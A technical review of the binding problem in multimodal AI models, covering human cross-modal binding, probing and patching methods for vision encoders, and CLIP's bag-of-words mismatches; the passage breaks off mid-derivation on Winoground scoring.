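# Binding across the senses in multimodal AI models

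## The binding problem and how multimodal models take in images and sound

Multimodal AI models are neural networks that accept more than one kind of input. Most take images and text, and some also take sound. If someone gives a model that takes all three a video of a barking dog and asks which animal is making the noise, the model will usually answer sensibly, even though its input arrived as pixels, a sound wave and typed text. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model joined the sight of the dog and the sound of the bark into a single internal record of the animal, or kept two records and used whichever one the question required.

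Behind this lies an older puzzle, which psychologists and neuroscientists call the binding problem. Picture a red square next to a blue circle, and then a blue square next to a red circle. The two pictures contain exactly the same colours and the same shapes, so a system that merely lists the features present ends up with the same list for both. Swapping the list for numbers doesn't help. If a network represents a scene by adding up one vector per feature, then

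$$\text{red} + \text{square} + \text{blue} + \text{circle} = \text{blue} + \text{square} + \text{red} + \text{circle}$$

and no later stage can work out from the sum which picture it came from. Binding means representing which features belong to the same object: that the square is the red thing and the circle the blue one.

A network could bind features by giving every combination its own unit, such as one for red squares and another for red circles, but it would need far more units. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, it takes thirty units to cover the single features and a thousand to cover the combinations, most of which will hardly ever appear in training. The network could instead keep the features separate and attach something to each, such as a location, that shows which ones go together.

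### How people bind what they see

The best-known account of binding in humans is Treisman and Gelade's *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980). They propose that the visual system registers colour, orientation, brightness and direction of movement early, automatically and across the whole visual field at once. It identifies objects later, as attention moves over the scene one location at a time. Attention, which they call the "glue", joins whatever features fall within the same focus into one object.

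The theory therefore makes a prediction about search times. In their first experiment, six people looked for a target on cards holding 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. Sometimes the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so neither colour nor shape alone identified it. Search times then rose linearly with the number of letters, consistent with a scan of about 60 milliseconds per letter. Each extra letter added roughly twice as much time on cards without a target as on cards with one, as expected if people check letters one by one and stop when they find the target. When the target was any blue letter or any S among the same brown Ts and green Xs, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds to the time people took to find it.

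If attention binds features together, people should sometimes combine them wrongly when their attention is elsewhere. Treisman and Gelade called these errors illusory conjunctions. In 1982, Treisman and Schmidt tested for them by flashing coloured shapes together with two black digits for a fifth of a second and asking people to report the digits first. On 18% of trials, people reported an object that mixed the features of two different ones. Attention's role in these errors is less certain than the errors themselves. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, objected that the attention conditions in that study also differed in how long the display stayed up, how uncertain people were about where to look and how soon they gave their report. Evidence also comes from R.M., a patient described by Friedman-Hill and colleagues in 1995, whose parietal lobe damage had left him unable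 to focus attention properly on single objects. He made such errors on 23% of trials, even with as long as ten seconds to look at two coloured letters.

In all these errors, people identify each feature correctly but combine the features incorrectly. Testing one feature at a time cannot detect this kind of error in a person or a model.

### Binding across the senses

Cross-modal binding joins what two kinds of input carry about the same object. It has fewer cues to rely on than the binding of colour and shape, which arrive through the same eye and from the same spot. Bizley, Maddox and Lee (2016), in *Defining Auditory-Visual Objects*, put most weight on timing. A friend's voice and mouth change together, for example, and this can link them in a crowded bar. Sight can change how a person perceives a sound, or only the decision they make about it, and the paper counts only a change in perception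 as binding. The two are hard to tell apart in experiments because both can produce exactly the same button presses.

They avoid this problem by asking about a feature that has nothing to do with the link. In one experiment they describe, people listened to two competing streams of sound, each fluctuating in loudness, and reported brief changes of pitch or timbre in one of them. They also watched a disc whose radius fluctuated in time with one of the streams. Listeners did better when the disc matched the stream they were following, although it gave no clue to when the pitch or timbre would change. It is hard to see how a bias in guessing could produce this result. If the disc and the sound had become one object, attention to any part of it would help people perceive the rest.

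Not everyone accepts that an automatic mechanism binds the senses. *Multisensory perception as an associative learning process* (2014) describes a listener at a jazz show who sees a cymbal jolt, hears it clang and experiences both as one event. It argues that the listener has simply learned the jolt and the clang as a single unit. The case for learning is even stronger for an image and its caption. The words "a brown dog" have no position in the photograph and share no rhythm with it, so only their meaning connects them to a particular region.

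A multimodal model could combine information about an object from different inputs in three ways. In a merged representation, one internal state carries the object's features in the same form whichever input supplied them, so the model would be in much the same state about the dog's colour after a photograph as after a sentence. In a linked representation, the information from each input stays separate, but a shared tag or index marks it as belonging to the same object. Binding IDs, which are vectors without content of their own that a model adds to the tokens of one object, would be such a tag. Under loose coupling, the model processes the inputs separately, with no lasting link between them, and compares them or picks one only when it produces the answer. A model could also mix these arrangements, for example by linking two inputs in its early layers and merging them later, or by merging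 colour and keeping everything else separate.

There is some evidence that the human brain uses a merged code for objects alongside separate codes for each sense. In *Experience transforms crossmodal object representations in the anterior temporal lobes*, Li, Ladyka-Wojcik and colleagues (2024) taught volunteers which sound went with which 3D-printed shape and scanned their brains before and after. Visual and auditory regions responded to the shapes and the sounds separately, as expected if an object were just a set of features stored in different places. But the temporal pole, near the front of the temporal lobe, came to respond differently to learned and unlearned pairings. All the pairings used the same three shapes and three sounds, so the parts alone can't explain the difference. In the neighbouring perirhinal cortex, an initial bias toward visual shape weakened with learning.

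*Combining Sensory Information* (Hillis, Ernst and colleagues, 2002) found that people lose access to the separate cues when they combine two visual cues, but not when they combine sight and touch, which suggests a limit on merging.

### The human standard for combining cues

Suppose a person both sees and hears something and has to point at it. Each sense gives an estimate of the location, $x_V$ for vision and $x_A$ for audition, with some random error of variance $\sigma_V^2$ or $\sigma_A^2$. If the errors are independent and both estimates concern the same thing, the most precise way to combine them is a weighted average in which each weight is proportional to 1/variance:

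$$\hat{s} = w_V x_V + w_A x_A, \qquad w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_A^2}, \qquad w_A = 1 - w_V$$

The variance of the result is $\sigma_V^2\sigma_A^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_A^2)$, which is always smaller than either variance alone.

Suppose a person sees a source at 10 degrees to the right, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and hears it at 14 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The variances are 1 and 4, so vision gets a weight of 0.8 and hearing 0.2. The person should place the source at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8 degrees. The combined variance is 4/5, so the standard deviation is 0.89 degrees, slightly more precise than sight alone.

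Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, tested whether people behave this way. Observers judged the position of a brief blob of light and a click, which the experimenters sometimes moved apart. When the blob was small, the click seemed to come from the light, as a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet. When the blob was so blurred that it spread over 64 degrees, judgements followed the click. With intermediate blur, they fell near the average of the two positions. The rule also predicts that combining the senses improves precision. This is the harder test, because a person who picked one sense on each trial would never do better than their better sense. When the two senses were about equally reliable, judgements from both together were more precise than the single-sense average by a mean factor of 1.425 across six observers,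 against a predicted 1.414. Only two of the six individually showed a statistically significant gain over their better sense.

This doesn't prove that people merge the two senses into one representation. Mandrigin argues in *Multisensory Integration and Sense Modalism* that apparent support for the weighting model doesn't show that experience has contents merged across the senses. Bizley and colleagues make a related point about ventriloquism, since a person could form two independent estimates and average them only when deciding. Good weighting rules out picking one input and ignoring the other, but it is consistent with both a merged representation and a late, well-judged comparison.

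The rule also assumes that both cues have the same cause, and often they don't. Nobody should average the position of a parked car with the sound of a bird. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, therefore added a step. Their ideal observer first works out the probability that the two cues share a cause, using Bayes' rule:

$$p = \frac{P(x_V, x_A \mid \text{one cause})\; p_{\text{common}}}{P(x_V, x_A \mid \text{one cause})\; p_{\text{common}} + P(x_V, x_A \mid \text{two causes})\,(1 - p_{\text{common}})}$$

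Here $p_{\text{common}}$ is the probability of a shared cause before the cues arrive. The further apart the cues are relative to their noise, the smaller $p$ becomes. The observer then averages the two estimates, giving weight $p$ to the fused estimate and $1-p$ to the estimate from the single sense. If we ignore the model's weak bias toward straight ahead, a person with $p = 0.5$ in the example above would place the sound at 0.5 × 10.8 + 0.5 × 14 = 12.4 degrees and the light at 10.4 degrees, so the two estimates move closer together but remain different.

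Körding and colleagues had 19 people report the positions of a flash and a tone on the same trial. Their model, with four free parameters, explained 97% of the variance in the responses, compared with 56% for a model that always fuses the two signals. The light had less influence on where people placed the sound as the two moved apart. This decline is gradual, with partial fusion at intermediate distances, according to the review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026).

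A cue conflict is a test of this kind, in which two inputs disagree about the same thing and the experimenter checks which one the answer follows, or whether it blends them. The most famous example is the McGurk effect, in which a person watches a mouth form "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and often hears "da". Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A deep neural network model of audiovisual speech recognition reports the McGurk*, restate the original explanation that "da" is a compromise between the conflicting cues, because it sounds much like "ba" and matches an open mouth about as well as "ga" does.

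The McGurk effect is real but less dependable than textbooks suggest. *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes* reports that about 98% of adults and 80% of preschool children heard the fused syllable in the original 1976 experiment. Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English*, tested 307 people on nine recordings and found rates of 48% in the Chinese group and 44% in the American group. Some people never experienced the illusion and others always did, and the recordings produced it on anywhere from 14% to 83% of trials. The human rate is therefore a poor benchmark for a model unless people and the model are given the same clips. Ma and colleagues have begun to make that comparison with AV-HuBERT, a speech recogniser, as has Portillo López (2026) in *Artificial Rigidities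 vs. Biological Noise*.

Hearing "da" strongly suggests that sight and sound have merged, though Bizley and colleagues point out that it could also come from a judgement that weighs two intact percepts. The model of speech perception in *Repeatedly experiencing the McGurk effect induces long-lasting changes in auditory speech perception* (2024) includes both separate and merged representations, with one for the heard syllable, one for the seen syllable and one for the combination, all present at once.

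### What enters a multimodal model

Nearly all these models are built on the transformer, a network that processes a sequence of vectors called tokens. In text, a token represents a word or part of one. Each layer updates every token, partly through attention, which adds information from other tokens in the sequence. An image encoder cuts an image into small squares and turns each into a vector called a patch token. Many encoders add a summary token, often written [CLS], that combines information about the whole image. By the last layer, a patch token contains a good deal of information about the surrounding image as well as its own square.

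Contrastive models put an image encoder next to a text encoder. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder turns a picture into one vector $u$ (from the summary token, in the transformer versions), its text encoder turns a caption into one vector $v$, and the score for the pair is the cosine of the angle between them. During training the model gets a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions. For image $i$ it computes

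$$P(\text{caption } j \mid \text{image } i) = \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(u_i, v_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how sharply scores turn into probabilities. Training pushes up the probability of the true caption, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to images. The two encoders never exchange anything along the way. They meet in a single number at the end, so only the binding that survives in one vector per side can affect the match.

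A vision-language model (VLM) passes the image to a language model instead. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model whose internals researchers often study, has a typical design. Its CLIP encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. LLaVA drops the summary token. A small network called a projector converts each patch token into a vector of the width the language model uses, and these 576 vectors go into the sequence as if they were words, usually before the user's question. Other designs compress the image into a few dozen tokens, or keep it outside the sequence and give the text access to it through extra attention layers. The companies behind the strongest closed models publish little about their designs.

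Each image token represents a square of the image rather than an object, so one dog may be spread over a hundred tokens, and nothing in the input marks them as belonging together. In most language models, a token can draw only on tokens that come before it, so when the image precedes the question, the image tokens can't use information from the words. The model can combine the two only later in the sequence, at the tokens of the question or the answer.

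Audio-visual language models add sound and video to the token sequence. An audio encoder takes a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and produces a token for each short slice. In Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025, a slice lasts about 40 milliseconds, so a second of sound becomes roughly 25 tokens. Video enters as a series of frames, each with its own patch tokens. Some models put all the video before all the sound, but Qwen2.5-Omni alternates the two in two-second chunks and labels tokens with their time. This gives the network access to timing, the cue that Bizley and colleagues consider most important, though whether it uses that cue depends on training.

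### Looking inside

Researchers have three main tools for finding out what a model does with these tokens. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier. They show the model thousands of scenes, record its internal activations at some layer and train the probe to predict from them, say, the colour of the square. If the probe does well on new scenes, the activations contain that information. But a powerful probe can combine information that the model has kept separate. Suppose a layer records only whether the red object is on the left and whether the square is on the left. The square is red exactly when those two answers agree. A linear probe, which can only add up evidence, can't get all four cases right, but a probe with a hidden layer can easily learn the rule. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that the model had bound the colour to the shape.

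Activation patching tests which activations cause a model's answer. Researchers show a VLM a red square and a blue circle and ask for the colour of the square, and the model answers "red". They ask the same question about a picture of a blue square and a red circle, and it answers "blue". Finally, they repeat the first run but overwrite the activations at a chosen layer and set of tokens with those from the second run. If the answer flips to "blue", the patched activations carried information that determines the answer. Repeating this for different components can narrow the search to a circuit, the small set of components that suffices for the task. Overwriting the last token's activations just before the output will flip nearly any answer, but this shows only that the model had already computed the answer by that point. A patch with no effect is also ambiguous, because another part of the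 network may carry the same information.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations into parts without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. It approximates an activation vector $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, or feature, each $f_i \ge 0$ is its strength in this case, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards a close match while keeping almost all the $f_i$ at zero. With luck each feature stands for one concept, and a researcher can look up what sets it off: a "red" feature that responds both to red patches and to the word "red" would suggest that the two inputs share a code. The match is never perfect, and people have to name the features after the fact. For binding there is a special catch. Finding "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" active all at once brings back the list from the beginning, which is the same for both pictures.

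A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use in its answer. An image encoder passes on a great deal that a given question doesn't need, and nothing in particular causes the network to erase it. The colour of the square may be fully readable in the patch tokens while the circuit that answers the question relies on something else, such as which colour covers the most area. Probing therefore has to be combined with patching, because a probe alone can locate the information needed for binding but can't show whether the model uses it.

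### Four tests of integration

For a claim that a model forms a unified object from several inputs, it helps to ask four questions in order of difficulty.

1. Can a probe decode the object? The probe has to recover the pairing, that the square is red, and not just the presence of red and of a square. It should also work on combinations and positions that it didn't meet in its own training. Failure is bad news for any kind of binding, at least at that layer. Success is compatible with all three arrangements, because each stream could hold its own bound object.

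2. Is the object in the same form across inputs? Here researchers train the probe on images and test it on sentences that describe the same scenes. With a merged representation it should work straight away. With a linked one it should fail on the contents, though a probe for the tag might carry over. A shared feature for "red" is not enough, since two inputs can use the same vocabulary without agreeing on which object is red.

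3. Does it drive the answer? In a merged representation, patching the one state should change what the model answers about the object, whichever input supplied the fact. If the model uses tags, swapping them should make it report the square's colour for the circle and leave the colours themselves untouched. Under loose coupling a patch should work only on the stream that the model happens to consult, or very late, where the choice between streams takes place.

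4. Does it hold under conflict and in new combinations? People fuse small disagreements, weight each source by its reliability and let go when the sources seem to have different causes. A loosely coupled model is more likely to follow one input wholesale and to switch to the other when the wording of the question changes. New combinations matter because knowledge of the world can stand in for binding. Treisman and Gelade remarked that even people whose attention is elsewhere are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. A model that has learned what usually goes with what will pass for one that binds until someone shows it the blue sun.

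## How image encoders record which features belong to one object

In most VLMs, the image encoder may bind an object's colour to its shape before any words are involved. Researchers have looked for this mainly in small, open vision transformers, which differ more in training than in architecture. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns to match images with captions, and many VLMs use one of the two as their encoder. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in missing patches, and a supervised encoder learns to name the main object in labelled photographs. DINOv2, from Meta, learns to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image. It offers the cleanest test of binding before language because it learns without text.

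### Measuring binding in bits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, describe each scene in two ways. The feature code $F$ has one entry per feature, which is 1 if that feature appears anywhere in the scene and 0 if it doesn't. The object code $O$ has one entry per possible object, such as "red square" or "blue circle". If $Z$ is the encoder's representation of the scene, then its binding information is

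$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

Here $H(O)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify which objects are present, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the average number still needed after a perfect decoder has read $Z$.

Some of this information comes from the features alone, since a scene with no red in it can't contain a red square. To leave that part out, Huang and colleagues use a conditional form:

$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

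The subtraction works because the objects in a scene determine its features.

Suppose a scene contains either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. Both scenes contain all four features, so $F$ never changes and $H(F) = 0$. The object code $O$ has two equally likely values, so $H(O) = 1$ bit. This bit is the binding information, and a representation that lists the features without recording how they are paired holds none of it.

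Nobody can calculate $H(O \mid Z)$ directly for a real encoder, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with a probe that assigns a probability $q$ to each possible object code. The probe's average loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(O \mid Z)\right] = H(O \mid Z) + D$$

where $D$ is zero if the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. The loss can therefore only overstate the missing information, and $H(O) - L$ is a lower bound on what the representation holds. In the two-object case, a probe that always gives the correct pairing a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, so the representation holds at least 0.85 bits. A probe stuck at 0.5 loses the whole bit, either because the pairing is missing or because the probe is too simple to find it. The conditional form has no such guarantee, because it subtracts an estimate of feature information that may itself be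 too low.

This definition counts information no matter how hard it is to extract. The raw pixels already contain all the binding information, and Huang and colleagues prove that no later layer can add any. An encoder can only preserve it or rearrange it so that a simpler decoder can read it. The type of probe that succeeds therefore matters as much as its score.

### One summary token or many patch tokens

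For their main experiment, Huang and colleagues generated a dataset called ColorShape from 8 colours and 8 shapes. For each image they picked six colours and six shapes, chose 18 of the 36 possible combinations so that every chosen colour and shape appeared, and scattered these objects without overlap. The test images have $H(O) = 39.9$ bits and $H(F) = 7.0$ bits, so knowing which features are present leaves much uncertainty about how they combine into objects. Training one probe on whole scenes would take far too many images, so they trained a separate probe for each possible object and gave it the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list. The sets of features in the test images never occurred in training.

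They then read DINOv2-Large in several ways. The percentages in the table are shares of the information available.

| Read from | Probe | Binding information | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
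| Patch tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

Almost everything the linear probe found was feature information. A quadratic probe can also multiply pairs of numbers from the vector, so it can detect a particular colour signal and a particular shape signal occurring together. The deep network, with about 3 million parameters, added only 1.5 bits to the quadratic probe's result, so most of the binding these probes could find in the summary token takes a quadratic form. Huang and colleagues also built each object's probe from a colour part and a shape part, so all red objects shared the same "red" part. The loss rose by only 2.4 bits, which suggests a systematic code for combinations rather than 64 unrelated ones.

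The 92.2% for the patch tokens is less remarkable than it looks, because the objects didn't overlap and the probe nearly always put its highest attention weight on a patch of the target object. Tokens there can carry both the colour and the shape because both are visible at that spot. Much of the binding therefore comes from location, as in Treisman and Gelade's theory, and the probe's attention picks the location. The result shows that the encoder kept each pairing where a simple decoder could find it, but not that it assembled objects out of scattered parts.

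Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, studied how a single vector loses the pairing between an object's colour and shape. They froze a SigLIP encoder, which produces 729 patch tokens, and trained probes to name the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 other objects, some of which shared its colour or its shape. They then swapped the target's colour or shape with another object's, which kept the number of objects of each colour and each shape the same, and counted a success only if the probe was right both before and after the swap. Probes on the summary token succeeded 3.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing. A probe that learned which patches to weight before averaging them reached 93.5%, and one that received the target's location reached 99.3%. Every method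 scored at least 99.6% when the target appeared alone, so the summary token did encode colour and shape. CLIP and SigLIP 2 showed the same pattern.

A plain average over the patches scored 3.5%. If an edit changes $M$ of $N$ patch tokens, the average moves only $M/N$ as far as those tokens do. For an object that covers 4 of 729 patches, that is about half a percent, and every other object in the scene also affects the average. SigLIP's own summary token did no better. It uses learned weights, but these don't depend on which object the question is about.

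Photographs are much harder than coloured shapes. Michalkiewicz and colleagues took pictures with two objects of the same kind in different colours and asked about each one, for example the animal above and the animal below. With the summary token, both answers were correct for 3.8% of the pairs. This rose to 17.0% when the question determined which patches to weight, and to 33.0% when the location was supplied. They attribute much of the remaining shortfall to noisy labels and objects with more than one colour. Even so, the near-perfect scores on coloured shapes are unlikely to carry over to photographs.

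Occlusion and image resolution also affect binding. Huang and colleagues measured both effects using the summary token joined to the average of the patch tokens, so the results describe a compressed representation of the image. In computer-generated 3D scenes, they lowered the camera so that objects hid more of one another, and the share of conditional binding information in DINOv2-Large fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. They also compared versions of CLIP that take images 224 and 336 pixels wide. The larger input raised the share from 47.7% to 56.4% on coloured shapes, but only from 68.1% to 68.5% on the 3D scenes. On photographs, the share rose slightly for colours (45.8% to 46.4%) and more for a wider set of attributes (39.9% to 45.6%).

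### Which patches belong together

A dog may cover a hundred patches, and its nose looks nothing like its tail. An encoder that represents the dog as one object needs some way to mark those patches as belonging together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for this with pairs of patches from photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Their probe takes the two patch vectors $x$ and $y$ and computes

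$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix, $b$ a learned number and $\sigma$ a function that turns any score into a probability. Most pairs come from different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. With DINOv2-Large, accuracy reached 90.2% about three quarters of the way through the network. It peaked at 84.2% for a supervised encoder, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE, all of similar size. Li and colleagues conclude that encoders acquire binding through particular kinds of training and don't get it automatically from the architecture.

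A probe could score well here by recognising kinds of objects, since patches from different kinds of objects can't belong to the same one. Li and colleagues therefore showed DINOv2-Large an image with identical red cars. Matching patches on two of the cars have the same content and differ only in position. The middle layers represented the cars as separate objects, but later layers increasingly represented them as one. The position of a patch also became harder to decode late in the network. This matters for VLMs because they usually take their patch tokens from near the end of the encoder. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses CLIP's second-to-last layer, but CLIP's same-object signal peaks about two thirds of the way through the encoder.

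A probe can also use nearness as a shortcut, because two random patches of one object tend to be close together. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) ran a similar probe on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and held object size fixed. The probe gave same-object pairs a probability of 0.74 at distances of up to three patches, but only about 0.5 to 0.6 beyond fifteen. It was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and the gap remained after matching for distance and for size. The 90% figure therefore averages over easy and hard pairs, and is weak evidence about whether an encoder can group distant patches of one bus or distinguish two neighbouring buses.

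Singal tested whether visible patches still group together and found that occlusion made no difference after controlling for object size. Huang and colleagues instead tested whether combinations of features survive in a compressed image, which may be why their results seem to contradict Singal's.

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) removes both shortcuts by comparing only patches on objects of the same category and balancing same-object and different-object pairs for distance and direction. Its score is the probability that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance. Across eight encoders, the plain similarity of patch vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63. Each layer of a transformer also runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, which compute how much each patch draws on every other patch. The attention patterns of the most selective heads scored as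 high as 0.81. Patches on one zebra tended to draw on the same region of the image even when they looked different, while pixel-identical copies of a zebra drew on different regions.

In DINOv2, the heads that kept the copies apart were in layer 10 of 12. The results of Li and colleagues would suggest that the representations of identical objects had begun to merge by then. Both findings can be true, since the distinction may have faded from most of the patch vector while a few heads still detect it. Plain similarity also weights every part of the vector equally, so it can miss a small component that a trained matrix would find.

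Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, studied continuity as a cue that an encoder might use to group patches. Continuity is the Gestalt psychologists' term for people's tendency to see pieces that form one smooth contour as a single thing. Tartaglini and Lepori placed two identical blobs a few pixels apart and trained the same-object probe on pairs of patches from them. They then tested it on intact blobs and on scrambled ones, whose patches they had rotated or shuffled. Accuracy was 6 to 12 points higher on intact blobs in all seven encoders. Part of the gap may come from the probe having trained only on intact blobs, which made the scrambled ones unfamiliar. The probe still scored above 80% on scrambled blobs, so continuity is only one of the cues.

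MAE did very well on this test and on the one in *Objects as Addresses*, after coming last on photographs:

| Training | Pairs in photographs (Li and colleagues) | Identical blobs (Tartaglini and Lepori) | Same-category objects, from attention (*Objects as Addresses*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| Supervised | 84.2% | 95.5% | 0.65 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 91.3% | 0.78 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 99.0% | 0.81 |
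| Guessing | 72.6% | 50.1% | 0.50 |

The first column comes from larger versions of the encoders, but size probably doesn't explain the reversal, since Singal also found a large MAE close to chance on photographs. Perhaps learning to fill in missing pixels preserves contours and positions, which are enough to separate two blobs, but doesn't teach the encoder that a wheel and a windscreen belong to one car. Whatever the reason, it is too strong to say that MAE doesn't bind.

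### Whether the encoder uses what probes find

Huang and colleagues concede that their probes can't show whether a model uses the binding information it holds. Interventions get closer to an answer.

At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues isolated the part of each patch vector that their probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches of the image. They then retrained a simple output layer to outline individual objects. The overlap between its outlines and the correct ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average for its object, using outlines drawn by people, the overlap rose to 37.0%. So this part of the vector matters, but reading it as binding assumes that the vector splits cleanly into features and binding. Shuffling would also do harm if the isolated part carried some colour or texture.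 Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on tasks.

Tartaglini and Lepori found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that respond when a contour continues from one patch into the next. Disabling the five most sensitive heads often hurt the same-object probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. They call these results "positive, but somewhat preliminary". Their main comparison uses the layer with the clearest effect in each model.

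*Objects as Addresses* reports the most precise intervention. In 215 photographs, the researchers took a patch on one person and replaced the component that determines where a single DINOv2 head attends with the same component from a patch on another person. The head's attention moved toward the second person, while random edits of the same size had little effect. Later heads still favoured the first person, so the edit controlled one head, but the rest of the network evidently had other information linking the patch to the first person.

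### What a VLM gains from patch tokens

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces CLIP's binding errors to the match between its image vector and its caption vector. A VLM's language model that receives patch tokens can instead use the question to select a region before combining anything. The gap that Michalkiewicz and colleagues found between summary-token probes and selective ones gives a rough idea of how much this selection helps.

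Access to the patches doesn't guarantee that the VLM binds correctly. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that the usual designs have no component dedicated to attaching a colour to its object, so the language model's ordinary attention layers have to do it. These layers may also lose some of the information the encoder captured. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that in LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the image tokens inside the language model did worse than the original SigLIP encoder on three of six probing tasks, all of which involve dividing an image into regions.

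Information can also reach the language model without affecting the answer. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) collected 83 cases in which the answers of one VLM, Qwen3-VL, barely responded to changes in the image, then tested six VLMs on them. Linear probes on each model's encoder distinguished changed images from unchanged ones 72% to 79% of the time, yet the answers seldom changed. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that in three VLMs, the evidence needed for the correct answer could be decoded from intermediate layers of the language model but had little influence on the output until the last layers. Both studies show a gap between what can be decoded and what the model uses, but they cover visual evidence in general and don't measure the gap for binding.

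In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced which image tokens caused a VLM's answers and found that influential tokens often lay outside the object in question. A probe that reads an object's own patches may therefore recover a pairing from tokens that the VLM hardly uses. Full VLMs still mix up objects that share features, as *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) shows for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

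Some newer models, including Gemma 4 12B, have no separate image encoder, so they have no stage where binding could finish before language enters. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares models with and without an encoder by how well they predict the text that accompanies an image. On shuffled images, the two kinds did almost equally well for five of six image types, so the encoder's advantage lay in information about layout, especially for reading text within images. Predicting text doesn't measure binding directly, but if patch tokens bind features largely by location, as the ColorShape results suggest, a model without an encoder has to learn a scene's layout before it can bind in the same way.

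## Why CLIP recognises colours and shapes but mismatches them with captions

CLIP's two encoders turn an image $x$ and a caption $y$ into one vector each, $f(x)$ and $g(y)$, and CLIP scores the pair by the cosine $s(x,y)$ between them. Given a picture of a red square and a blue circle, CLIP scores "a red square and a blue circle" well above a caption about a dog. But it scores "a blue square and a red circle" about as highly as the correct caption, and its choice between the two is close to chance.

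Contrastive training does little to teach CLIP which colour goes with which shape. The mismatched captions in a training batch mostly describe unrelated images, so detecting something red is often enough to pick the right caption. The pairing would matter only if the batch also contained a caption that combined the same words differently, which rarely happens in a random batch.

### The bag-of-words finding

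OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 works from CLIP vectors. According to *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), it was worse at attaching attributes to objects than GLIDE, a comparable generator, perhaps because the CLIP vector doesn't explicitly bind the two.

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test of 400 examples. Each has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model passes the text test if each image scores higher with its own caption, the image test if each caption scores higher with its own image, and the group test if it passes both.

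| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

Winoground mixes many kinds of word swap. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested attributes separately. Their benchmark, ARO, has 28,748 such cases, including "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They concluded that CLIP treats a caption much like a bag of words, an unordered collection. They also found that standard tests had hidden this, since shuffling the words in the captions of two popular image-search datasets made most models do only slightly worse.

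Part of CLIP's very low Winoground score comes from how the test compares images. Write the two image vectors as $\bar I + d$ and $\bar I - d$ and the two caption vectors as $\bar C + e$ and $\bar C - e$, all four of length 1. Then $d$ contains whatever distinguishes the images, and $e$ whatever distinguishes the captions. Multiplying out the scores, both images prefer the right caption exactly when

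$$d\cdot e > |\bar I\cdot e|$$

and both captions prefer the right image exactly when

$$d\cdot e > |d\cdot \bar C|$$

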